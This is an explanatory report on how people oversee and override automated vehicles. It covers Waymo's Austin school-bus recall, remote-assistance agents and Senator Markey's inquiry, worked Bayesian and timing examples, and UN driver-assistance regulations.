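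In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after its cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to new prediction software released that August. A car would stop for a bus, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The report's description of the problem doesn't mention remote advice. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for a bus over keeping out of the way.

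That repair alone would not help a car that received the wrong answer about the bus's signals. The January incident, eight weeks after the update, therefore shows a second way a car can stop correctly but then set off too early.

The NTSB had not published a final report by early December 2026. Meanwhile, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, NHTSA began a recall query in November covering 2,895 cars. It is re-examining the repair because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, and it will look for their causes. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of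 incidents confidential. It would also help to know how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer, since a single case can't show whether the Michigan agent's mistake was rare or common.

Much of the evidence came from people outside Waymo. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the Austin school district had counted 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026). The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In a November email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused, saying its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause during school hours would have prevented the January incident whether the software or the agent was at fault.

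### How much a "No" should count

The Austin taxi had already stopped when it asked, so the agent's answer mattered only if it could set the car moving again. A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable such an answer would have to be. Suppose the software gives a probability of 70% that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer wrongly 5% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the signals are active as

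(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.035 / 0.32 ≈ 0.11

The answer has cut the probability from 70% to 11%, which looks like good reason to drive on. But the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the signals are active and the car passes, it endangers children. If they are off and the car waits, it loses a little time. Waiting has the lower expected cost when

0.11 × (cost of wrongly passing) > 0.89 × (cost of a needless wait)

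which means whenever wrongly passing costs more than about eight times as much as a needless wait. If the needless wait lasts half a minute, driving on is justified only if illegally passing a bus full of children is no worse than a delay of about four minutes. Few people would accept that.

The result depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Probability before asking | Agent's error rate | Probability after "No" | Waiting is right if wrongly passing costs more than |
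|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 11% | 8 needless waits |
| 70% | 20% | 37% | 1.7 needless waits |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 1 needless wait |
| 70%, two agents both answer "No" | 5% each | 0.6% | 155 needless waits |

The second row may be closer to practice than the first. Cars send requests when their software has trouble interpreting a scene, and if the cause is glare or an obstructed view, a person may have trouble too. An agent who is right 95% of the time overall could do much worse on the requests that matter most. The last row assumes that the two agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both look at the same poor picture.

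If wrongly passing is a hundred times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on after a single "No" only if agents err less than about once in 230 answers. If they err more often, the car should wait whatever they answer, so asking them is pointless. Waymo writes that it measures its agents' correctness, but its letter gives no error rates. The NTSB has not published how likely the taxi's software thought it was that the signals were active, or how the software weighed the agent's reply.

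### Why the software did not reject the answer

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that the car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

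The car's ability to refuse unsafe advice protects against some kinds of bad advice better than others. When an agent helps with planning by proposing a path, the software can compare the path with what its sensors detect and refuse to drive into a cyclist. The question about the bus was about perception. The software asked it because it was unsure how to read the signals, so it had little to check the answer against. McNamara's account of how the car refuses unsafe advice is about paths, and the Austin taxi may have had no obstacle in its path.

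Drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child may run out too late for anyone to brake. That risk remains even if, as Waymo could argue, the car was still able to brake for a child. Waymo made this argument about the earlier incidents in its recall report, noting that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working as the cars passed. In one of the Austin incidents that Reuters describes, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

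### What the companies would not disclose

Markey's inquiry began on 3 February 2026 with fourteen questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None disclosed how often remote staff help their vehicles. May Mobility objected that companies count such sessions differently, so the figures could mislead. Nuro feared creating security vulnerabilities, Tesla cited trade secrets, and Aurora answered only that the frequency varies. Motional came closest, reporting that static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Those percentages show how the mix of interactions has changed, but not how often they occur.

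Waymo argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about its software because most turn out to need no answer. The company also reported that requests per mile had fallen. The raw number is indeed as easy to misread as California's old disengagement counts. A cautious car that sends many unnecessary requests would look worse than one that drives on when it should have requested help. But Waymo also withheld another figure Markey had asked for, the proportion of sessions that led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude the requests that the software resolved alone.

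Crash reports don't supply the missing information. Waymo and Zoox point out that they let NHTSA publish their collision descriptions unredacted, but the taxi in Austin hit nothing, so its drive past the bus would not have appeared in a collision report.

Markey's office did obtain figures on how long a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent.

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
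|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | No figure |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | No figure |
| Nuro | 200 | No figure |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure | No figure |

Markey's office treats the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is relevant to Tesla's direct control of its cars. When an agent gives advice instead, the network causes only a small part of the wait, because the agent needs seconds to look and answer. At 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car travels 1.6 metres in the 100 milliseconds between Waymo's two figures, and 78 metres in five seconds. The total time to an answer would therefore be more useful to know,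 but Waymo says only that it is a matter of seconds.

Markey's other main concern was overseas staff. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses them. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the US. The report raises the questions of whether the agent in the Austin incident held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. But according to the NTSB, that agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's connections are faster, so overseas staffing does not explain the error. One mistake in Michigan also does not show that agents in the Philippines perform as well as those in the US, which would require comparing error rates for the same kinds of question at each site.

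Working conditions may matter as much as location. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Remote agents have to understand one unfamiliar scene after another, without having seen what led up to each. This differs from the hours of uneventful watching that wore down the drivers in the month-long studies.

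### Cars per agent

Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. By the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, the number covered by two recalls (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If 70 agents were still on duty, there would now be about 64 cars per agent, but the February count is the latest available, and Waymo expects its staffing to change with the rate of requests.

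The ratio also overstates how many cars an agent serves at once, because part of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo's cars were driving a combined four million miles or so a week in February, which is about 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 20 mph, about 1,200 of them were moving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent on duty.

Seventy agents can't drive 1,200 taxis, so people are not secretly driving the cars. But these numbers don't show whether there are enough agents to answer carefully. If each car on the road sent one request an hour that needed a human answer, an agent would have about three and a half minutes for each. At ten requests an hour, the agent would have about 21 seconds. The actual request rate is unknown because all seven companies withheld it.

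### Disclosure and public trust

Secrecy about remote staff seems to have done Waymo some harm. Futurism, citing a Wired report, reports that the lack of detail allowed conspiracy theories to spread online that the fleet was not autonomous at all. People who believe this trust the software less than its driving record justifies. Others have never heard of the remote staff and may credit the software with decisions a person made.

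Disclosure could correct both errors, but it might also lower trust overall. Several of the driver experiments are relevant, though none involved remote staff. Some drivers in the second Honda study took the car's need for their input as a sign that it was not very capable, and passengers might conclude the same from a call to remote staff in Michigan. But the drivers whom Kraus et al. warned about sensor glare kept their trust when the car later stopped because of it, so people may take a request for help more calmly if they know in advance that the car may make one. A human backup might even reassure passengers, as the experimenter's second set of controls may have reassured participants on the Virginia test track. Remote agents wouldn't justify that confidence, because they don't watch the car and can't brake for it in an emergency.

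The details of a disclosure affect what people learn from it. One news story reported that Waymo employed 70 agents in total, then corrected this the next day because 70 was only the number on duty at one time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which suggests that they watch the cars constantly, though Waymo says they don't. Passengers can learn little from the number of agents about how far to trust a car. They would learn more from how often an agent's answer changes what the car does and how often those answers are wrong.

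To test whether telling people about remote staff improves the calibration of their trust, researchers could describe two robotaxi services to different groups, one whose remote agents rarely err and one whose agents err often, and give the error rates to only some participants in each group. If disclosure improves calibration, trust in the two services should differ more among the people who saw the rates. An equal fall in trust for both services would mean that people had reacted to the presence of humans and ignored how well they did the job. A survey that asked only whether people would trust a robotaxi less after hearing about remote staff would not measure calibration.

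### Regulation as of December 2026

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, though at least one company, Zoox, operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements for it. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices and announced that he was working on a bill to regulate them. No bill appears to have followed by early December.

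Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a different federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters want national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (July 2026). The bill could affect what remote staff do when a car blocks a fire engine, but it does not set a standard for the advice they give.

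Some local rules deal with the staff more directly. In their letters, Zoox and Nuro refer to California requirements on training remote workers and adding them to a company's permits. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a Washington, D.C., council bill revised in November would let the city limit remote operators' hours, cap the number of cars per operator and require a driving licence. The agent in Michigan could have met all three D.C. conditions and still answered "No", so a city that wanted to prevent a similar mistake would also need to know how often operators are wrong.

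Regulators have acted faster on where the cars may drive. In November, after Waymo cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones, California banned the company's driverless trips on the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway trips nationwide. Rivers describes two recalls, one of which covers those incidents. The other covers cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, which on the surface is the same mistake as in Austin.

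## Dividing authority between the person and the vehicle

The taxi in Austin drove on because someone gave it a wrong answer. In other cars, the person might answer too late or not at all. Designers of any car that shares decisions with a person therefore have to settle who may start a change, who may veto it, how long each has to do so, and what the car does if no answer comes.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of international rules for partial automation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), allows three ways of starting a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

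| Who starts the manoeuvre | The driver's part | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Commands it unprompted | No manoeuvre |
| The car, with confirmation | Approves the car's proposal | No manoeuvre |
| The car alone | Receives notice, where possible at least 3 seconds ahead | The car goes ahead |

If the driver doesn't respond, a car that needs confirmation won't act, while one that can act alone will go ahead. An attentive driver can prevent a bad lane change either way, so the choice of design matters most for a driver who is distracted or slow. Requiring confirmation protects that driver better, unless approving the car's proposals has become a habit.

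The car can also veto a manoeuvre. Even after the driver approves a lane change, the car must not begin it if something is blocking the other lane or if the reason for changing lanes no longer applies. The car also must not begin a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about inattention.

### How much speed and skill each form of control takes

A driver can take over completely, share the steering, choose a manoeuvre, or give the car information.

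| Form of control | How fast the person must act | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | Several corrections a second | Understand the whole scene and drive |
| Blended steering | Continuously, with the car still helping | Judge a small change of position |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Before the opportunity passes | Know what is possible and want the right thing |
| Supplying information | Before the car commits itself to a plan | Recognise one thing the car has missed |

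Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, estimates that someone parking by hand checks and corrects the car every 100 to 500 milliseconds. He then imagines a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the bare soil around a tree. The driver could protect the tree by taking over and parking the car herself. She could also protect it while leaving the parking to the car, by pressing a button each time the car should change direction, telling it to turn back further from the tree, or standing in front of the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle.

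Blended steering needs a rule for whose input takes priority, and Regulation No 171 gives priority to the driver. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight. The automation may stay on while the driver makes small corrections, such as steering around a pothole. If the driver accelerates harder than the car, the car resumes control of the speed afterwards, but if the driver brakes harder, it must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. A driver who brakes briefly for a merging truck therefore has to remember that the car is no longer managing its speed. Keeping the automation on through small steering corrections may also encourage drivers to intervene, since owners of cars that allow this were readier to steer away from a hazard in the IIHS survey.

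Choosing a manoeuvre suits people who are out of practice at driving. Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019), in *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, give the example of a passenger who wants to overtake a truck because it blocks the view. The passenger could order this by voice or gesture. The available manoeuvres keep changing, because the car can pull over only where there is a space and can turn only if it has room to slow down, so Detjen and colleagues suggest highlighting the current options on the windscreen. Their short workshop paper sets out research questions and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would choose well.

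The forms of shared authority that require the least from the person also depend the most on the car. For example, a driver who tells the car about a truck still needs the car to brake.

### Meaningful human control

A person may be able to reach the brake pedal and still have little say in what the car does. Philosophers developed the idea of meaningful human control to describe what is missing in such cases. The idea is that people should remain morally responsible for an automated system even when they are not operating it, and it has two conditions.

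- Tracking: the vehicle responds to the relevant reasons of the people its driving affects. These range from moral reasons, such as obeying the law, to plans such as getting home, choices such as overtaking, and details such as steering smoothly.
- Tracing: what the vehicle does leads back to at least one person who was in a position to understand it and answer for it.

Neither condition requires a person to drive. A driverless taxi could satisfy both if it gave cyclists enough room and someone at the company had understood and approved how it did so.

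Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, examined tracking in 99 of Nordhoff's interviews with Tesla drivers. They searched the transcripts for passages where drivers mentioned both a driving task, such as braking, and feeling safe or trusting the car, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. These totals cover accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

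| | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted the car | Lacked trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car tracked the driver's reasons | 41 | 0 | 22 | 1 |
| The car did not | 13 | 37 | 2 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted, but in 13 of 50 passages they felt safe even though it didn't do what they wanted. Some felt safe because they were ready to step in, such as the driver who kept a foot over the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed the car knew better, including one who was impressed when it moved into a lane that only later turned out to be faster. Only the second kind of confidence, which rests on the car's ability rather than the driver's, would be dangerous if the driver stopped watching.

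The link between tracking and feelings is probably weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers judged both from the same passage, and a driver who felt unsafe would naturally say the car had done something wrong. The table also covers only the driver's reasons, and a car can please its driver by cutting in front of someone else.

Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, brings in other people's reasons. He interviewed experts on automated vehicles about everyday dilemmas, and they described several kinds of reasons that apply at once and depend on the situation. He therefore adds a layer of software that evaluates the planner's possible paths against the reasons of the people involved, leaving the existing planning and control software in place.

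He also tested whether the two conditions can be measured. In simulator experiments, recordings of driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking in particular events. They could not establish tracing, since a log can record that a driver braked but not whether the driver understood what the car was about to do.

One proposition accompanying the dissertation, which Suryana offers for debate, is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" seems too strong, since professional pilots and anaesthetists feel responsible during quiet hours. But if the proposition is even partly right, drivers of partially automated vehicles will feel less responsible the smoother the drive is, while their legal duty to supervise stays the same.

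### One overtaking decision

Suppose a car with partial automation is following a cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The driver wants to get past, the cyclist wants room, and the law forbids crossing the line. The car could wait, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line and leave a wide gap. The scores below are invented, and a score of 1 means that a path fully respects a reason.

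| Path | Driver's progress | Cyclist's room | Traffic law | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Cross the line | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

Crossing the line scores best on both measures. If an oncoming car rules it out, squeezing past has the highest average score, while waiting has the highest minimum score. Both measures take account of everyone's reasons, so tracking alone doesn't determine what the car should do. Someone has to decide how far a driver's hurry may count against a cyclist's safety. Suryana's method for scoring paths makes that decision visible, though no easier, by including a separate function for the balance between people.

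Regulation No 171 forbids the car from proposing a manoeuvre that crosses a line it is not allowed to cross. A driver who thinks it sensible to pass wide across such a line has to steer the car themselves.

Tracing then depends on whether the driver or the car made the pass. If the driver steers across the line, the driver chose to do so, could see the road and can answer for it. If the car squeezes past by itself, the driver may have had a second or two to realise how narrow the gap would be. The people who set the scores had months to consider it, so the outcome traces back to them more convincingly than to the driver, but only if the company recorded who chose the scores and why.

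### Interventions that end by themselves

Herrmann, who works on human-centred technology at Ruhr University Bochum, argued in a July 2026 preprint that designers should build in "intervenability", a systematic way for people to temporarily change what an automated process is doing without shutting it down. When the intervention ends, the automation should resume and make clear that it has done so.

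Herrmann's best example is automatic emergency braking in trucks. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in so closely that the truck brakes when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch the system off near slip roads and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann would give them a button that pauses it for a set time. A 30-second pause at 80 km/h would leave the truck without automatic emergency braking for about 670 metres, whereas a driver who forgets to switch the system back on could be without it for the rest of the day. The system would still be off where cars are merging, so a truck that could distinguish a car cutting in from a real emergency would be better than one with either a pause button or an off switch.

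Herrmann also separates interventions from lasting changes, which he calls reconfiguration. By this definition, marking the truck in the Honda prototype is an intervention, because the car soon discards the driver's input, while the Porsche cruise control reconfigures itself. He proposes that the automation record interventions and, when people keep making the same one, suggest a lasting change for a person to approve. Drivers in the Porsche study might have welcomed this, because the learning version sometimes puzzled them.

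Little evidence supports the argument so far. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort, from a simple pause to changes that affect several processes at once, and acknowledges that he derived the levels from theory. He assigns the second-lowest level to taking over until the car has passed a construction site, because driving relies on familiar routines. That ranking may be right about the effort of planning, but it understates the difficulty for someone who has just looked up from a film.

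### Overrides that come too late

Herrmann wants people to be able to intervene without having to monitor the automation in detail. This is reasonable for slow or foreseeable events, because the car can alert people to them, but not for a sudden failure, because nobody will notice it in time.

UN delegates endorsed wider rules for driver assistance in January 2026. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the council's automation specialist Frank Mütze objects that drivers remain fully responsible in law, yet must supervise for long periods and then "intervene in a split second". ETSC adds that a camera can detect whether drivers are looking at the road but not whether they are thinking about it. The introduction to Regulation No 171 acknowledges the same limit.

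An override adds safety only when people can use it in time. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors. Drivers with six seconds to respond might prevent 95 crashes, while drivers with one and a half seconds might prevent 10. If the law blames drivers for every crash they fail to prevent, they are blamed for 5 crashes in the first case and 90 in the second, though few of those 90 drivers could have done any better. The manufacturer also has less reason to correct the errors, because drivers are liable for them.

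In Tempe, by contrast, the operator could probably have used the override in time but was not watching the road. Dividing blame fairly requires distinguishing these two situations, and that takes evidence about how quickly ordinary drivers respond after an hour of supervising an uneventful drive.

Regulation No 171 partly addresses the objection. It requires that the driver can still control the car's actions, including those caused by a failure, allowing for reaction time. The protection this gives depends on the reaction times that manufacturers assume. The three seconds' notice before a manoeuvre leaves little margin, since the only two drivers who intervened on the Virginia test track took two to three seconds to brake.

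ETSC's objection shows that an override is a poor reason to hold the driver responsible for everything that follows. It doesn't show that removing the override would help. ETSC offers no crash figures for the new features, and preventing even 10 crashes is worthwhile.

### Questions that change the driver's attention

A car could reduce the risk of a late takeover by checking whether the driver is ready. Feng describes a car with conditional automation that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may understand the scene, but may also be answering out of politeness or confidence that the car will handle it.

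The trouble is that the car caused the glance it is now using as evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the car starts out 50% sure that the driver is ready, and that ready drivers look up at roadworks unprompted 80% of the time and unready ones 20% of the time. An unprompted glance then raises the probability of readiness to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

If the car asks the driver to look, almost everyone will. With 98% of ready drivers and 90% of unready ones looking up, the same glance raises the probability only to

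0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

The eye tracker is as accurate as before, but its readings are now almost useless for judging whether the driver is ready. Software trained on drivers who looked up without being prompted would greatly overestimate readiness here.

A better question would be which of two lanes is open. If 90% of ready drivers answer correctly and half the unready ones guess correctly, a right answer raises the probability of readiness to 0.64. Looking for the open lane may also make a driver ready. Feng points out that researchers have not yet separated the readiness a question reveals from the readiness it produces. In a test-track study, conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis did not establish whether they took over any better.

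Asking also takes time and attention that the driver may need for the road. Under Feng's rule, a question is worthwhile only if its likely benefit to the driving decision outweighs the time and attention it takes. Wording matters as well, because a car that says "you can continue reading" must then let the driver do so. Feng's paper synthesises earlier research and does not test a talking car.

### When the car should speak

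Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, did test one, though with passengers rather than drivers. Their 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated driverless car while watching the road or using a phone. In one version, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it followed a fixed plan that took account of what the passenger was doing. For instance, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds to report a later arrival time, and did not mention a pedestrian the passenger could see.

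| Average rating (1 to 7) | Speaks at every event | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Speaking selectively made the ride less disruptive without measurably changing trust. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust runs from about −0.5 to +0.5 points, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible. Usefulness fell because the car left some events unannounced. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones. The low usefulness of silence is partly a result of the question itself, since an unheard message can hardly be useful.

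Some passengers missed the announcements because the messages had shown them that the car had noticed something. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who trusted automated vehicles more before the ride also viewed the selective version more favourably (the correlation for appropriateness was 0.79). A car might therefore talk more to distrustful passengers at first, but its explanations should be accurate, because wrong ones reduce people's confidence in its driving.

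None of these passengers would ever have to drive. A Level 3 driver might have to, and a message held back for 20 seconds could arrive too late for the driver to respond in time.

### A time budget for roadworks

Suppose Feng's car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, while the driver watches a film. The car detects roadworks ahead but cannot determine whether it can get through. It can ask a question, wait and gather more information, request a takeover, or stop. The figures here are assumptions chosen to show the method.

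- Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 125 metres to stop.
- The driver gets 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, after which the car brakes.
- A question takes 7 seconds: 3 to say, 3 for the reply and 1 to interpret it.

If the roadworks are 600 metres away, the car must start braking after (600 − 125) / 25 = 19 seconds. Subtracting 10 seconds for the takeover leaves 9 for anything else.

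| Distance to roadworks | Latest time to start braking | Time left for questions | Time left if the car first slows to 54 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 19 s | 9 s | 26 s |
| 400 m | 11 s | 1 s | 12 s |
| 300 m | 7 s | None | 6 s |

At 600 metres the car can ask one question. If it waits more than two seconds, for example to see which lane the traffic ahead is using, it can no longer ask. At 400 metres it has to request a takeover almost immediately. At 300 metres it must slow down to give the driver the full 10 seconds.

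Slowing early helps in every row because it gives the car time to ask a question, even at 400 metres, and makes a mistake by either party less serious. This illustrates Feng's argument that the car should plan its conversation and its driving together. If the car held its speed while waiting for a reply, it would use up the distance it would need if none came.

The car also needs a response to each possible reply. "I'm ready" is weak evidence, so the car should go straight to the takeover request. A correct answer about the open lane is better evidence, but it brought the probability that the driver is ready to only 64%. If handing over to an unready driver is ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should hand over only when that probability is at least 90%. It therefore needs further evidence, such as hands on the wheel and a steady gaze at the road. If the reply is unclear, asking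 again would use time reserved for the takeover. If there is no reply, the car should keep control and prepare to stop.

Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, because the car may be hit from behind. The best fallback would be to slow down with the hazard lights on and pull onto the shoulder if there is one.

### UN rules in December 2026

The UN rules treat partial and conditional automation very differently. The rules bind the countries that apply them, including the members of the European Union but not the United States.

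Under Regulation No 171, in force since September 2024, the driver of a car with partial automation remains responsible throughout. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the original text, it has to warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds and intensify the warning within another 3 seconds. No more than 5 seconds after that, it must signal the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 10 seconds of the first intensified warning. Up to 18 seconds can therefore pass between the driver looking away and the start of the stop, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 650 metres. A driver may count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, although manufacturers must also address repeated short glances away.

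The regulation has changed quickly. A first set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It added provisions for manoeuvres that the car starts itself and let some cars omit the reminders to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). A second set goes further and, according to ETSC, lets cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere, including in cities.

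UN delegates adopted this second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Amendments become binding only after countries have had six months to object, so the set was not yet in force in early December.

Some governments had doubts about the pace. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked in January whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that each new version added uses and did not correct safety faults in the previous one, which doesn't answer the question. Norway's representative warned that combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The driver would then have much the same role as a Level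 3 driver but the duties of a Level 2 driver.

For conditional automation on motorways, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) puts the automated lane-keeping system in primary control once the driver has activated it. When the car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", it must switch off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens, though a film on the driver's own tablet would keep playing. Ebinger and colleagues recommended this switch-off after their simulator study. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes and for bringing the car to a safe state (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022)).

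The UN forum also adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, and monitor the vehicles in use. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.
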